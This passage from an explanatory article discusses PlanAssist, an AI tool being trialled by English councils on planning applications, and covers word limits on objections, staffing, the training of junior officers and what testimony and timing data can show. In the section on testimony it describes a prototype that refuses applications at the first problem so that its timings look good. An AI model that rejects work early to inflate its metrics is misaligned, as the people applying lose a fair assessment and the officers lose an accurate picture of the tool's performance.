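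A word limit seems the better of these options for home extensions. It applies equally to everyone and doesn't require anyone to detect AI. A neighbour can explain a loss of light in far fewer than 1,000 words. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that barriers to public services tend to deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Councils should therefore still accept letters and phone calls from people who struggle with online forms.

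### Whether the tool replaces planners

Ministers say PlanAssist won't replace planners' expertise. Ian Murray, the minister for data and modern digital government, said the aim was to take "admin off their desks". MHCLG wants officers to spend the time they save talking to residents, visiting sites and working on complex cases.

By contrast, Hamdache, a councillor, told the committee that when he asked Islington's planning department how it hoped to spend the extra income from higher planning fees, the answer "was technology rather than people". He was summarising what officials told him, and Islington is not one of the fifteen councils testing PlanAssist. His account doesn't show that the council plans to cut posts, since a department that can't recruit planners may find it easier to buy technology.

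Murray's promise and Hamdache's account could both be accurate, because a council can keep relying on planners' judgement while employing fewer planners. If a tool saves a team of ten officers 10% of their hours and one officer leaves, the council can keep the post vacant and still get through the same amount of work. Nobody loses their job and officers still make every decision, but they have no extra time for complex cases or residents.

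Tight budgets make this outcome fairly likely. People in local government told Peters that councils couldn't afford to hire enough staff to handle the surge in complaints. David Catling, a digital transformation specialist, said, "You can't throw more humans at it." A council this short of money may treat any time saved as a budget saving unless someone has reserved that time for other work.

PlanAssist could weaken the training of junior officers in the longer term. They often learn on simple applications by looking up the policies, measuring the drawings and writing the report themselves. If they mostly edit AI drafts instead, they may be slower to develop the judgement they need to correct the tool or handle a large housing scheme. Councils could reduce this risk by having trainees assess some applications without PlanAssist.

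Nobody has reported job losses caused by PlanAssist, and it is too early to expect any. The fifteen councils could help settle the argument by publishing how many planning posts they have and how many are filled, before the tool arrives and again a year later.

### Testimony and timing data

Kiely found a fault that timing the prototype would not have revealed. A prototype that refuses an application as soon as it finds a problem may be very fast, so its time savings would look good. Officers can also explain why a saving is small. For example, they may not trust the measurements and so redo them all. They may also notice that a fluent draft makes it harder to form their own view, and they could describe this long before anyone measured it in an experiment.

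Testimony is much weaker evidence of how common something is. People remember the 500 emails because they were so unusual. Shahid's remark that "half the stuff has been made up" came from legal sessions about problem cases, so it is not evidence of what share of objections contain invented material. MHCLG's happy testers may be typical, but the ministry hasn't said how many it asked or whether any disliked the tool.

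The beta could produce better testimony if independent interviewers spoke confidentially to every officer who had used PlanAssist, including those who had stopped. They should also speak to homeowners and neighbours, whose experience of PlanAssist is missing from the public record. A neighbour could say whether the officer's report answered the point in their letter, and the interviewer could check this by comparing the two.
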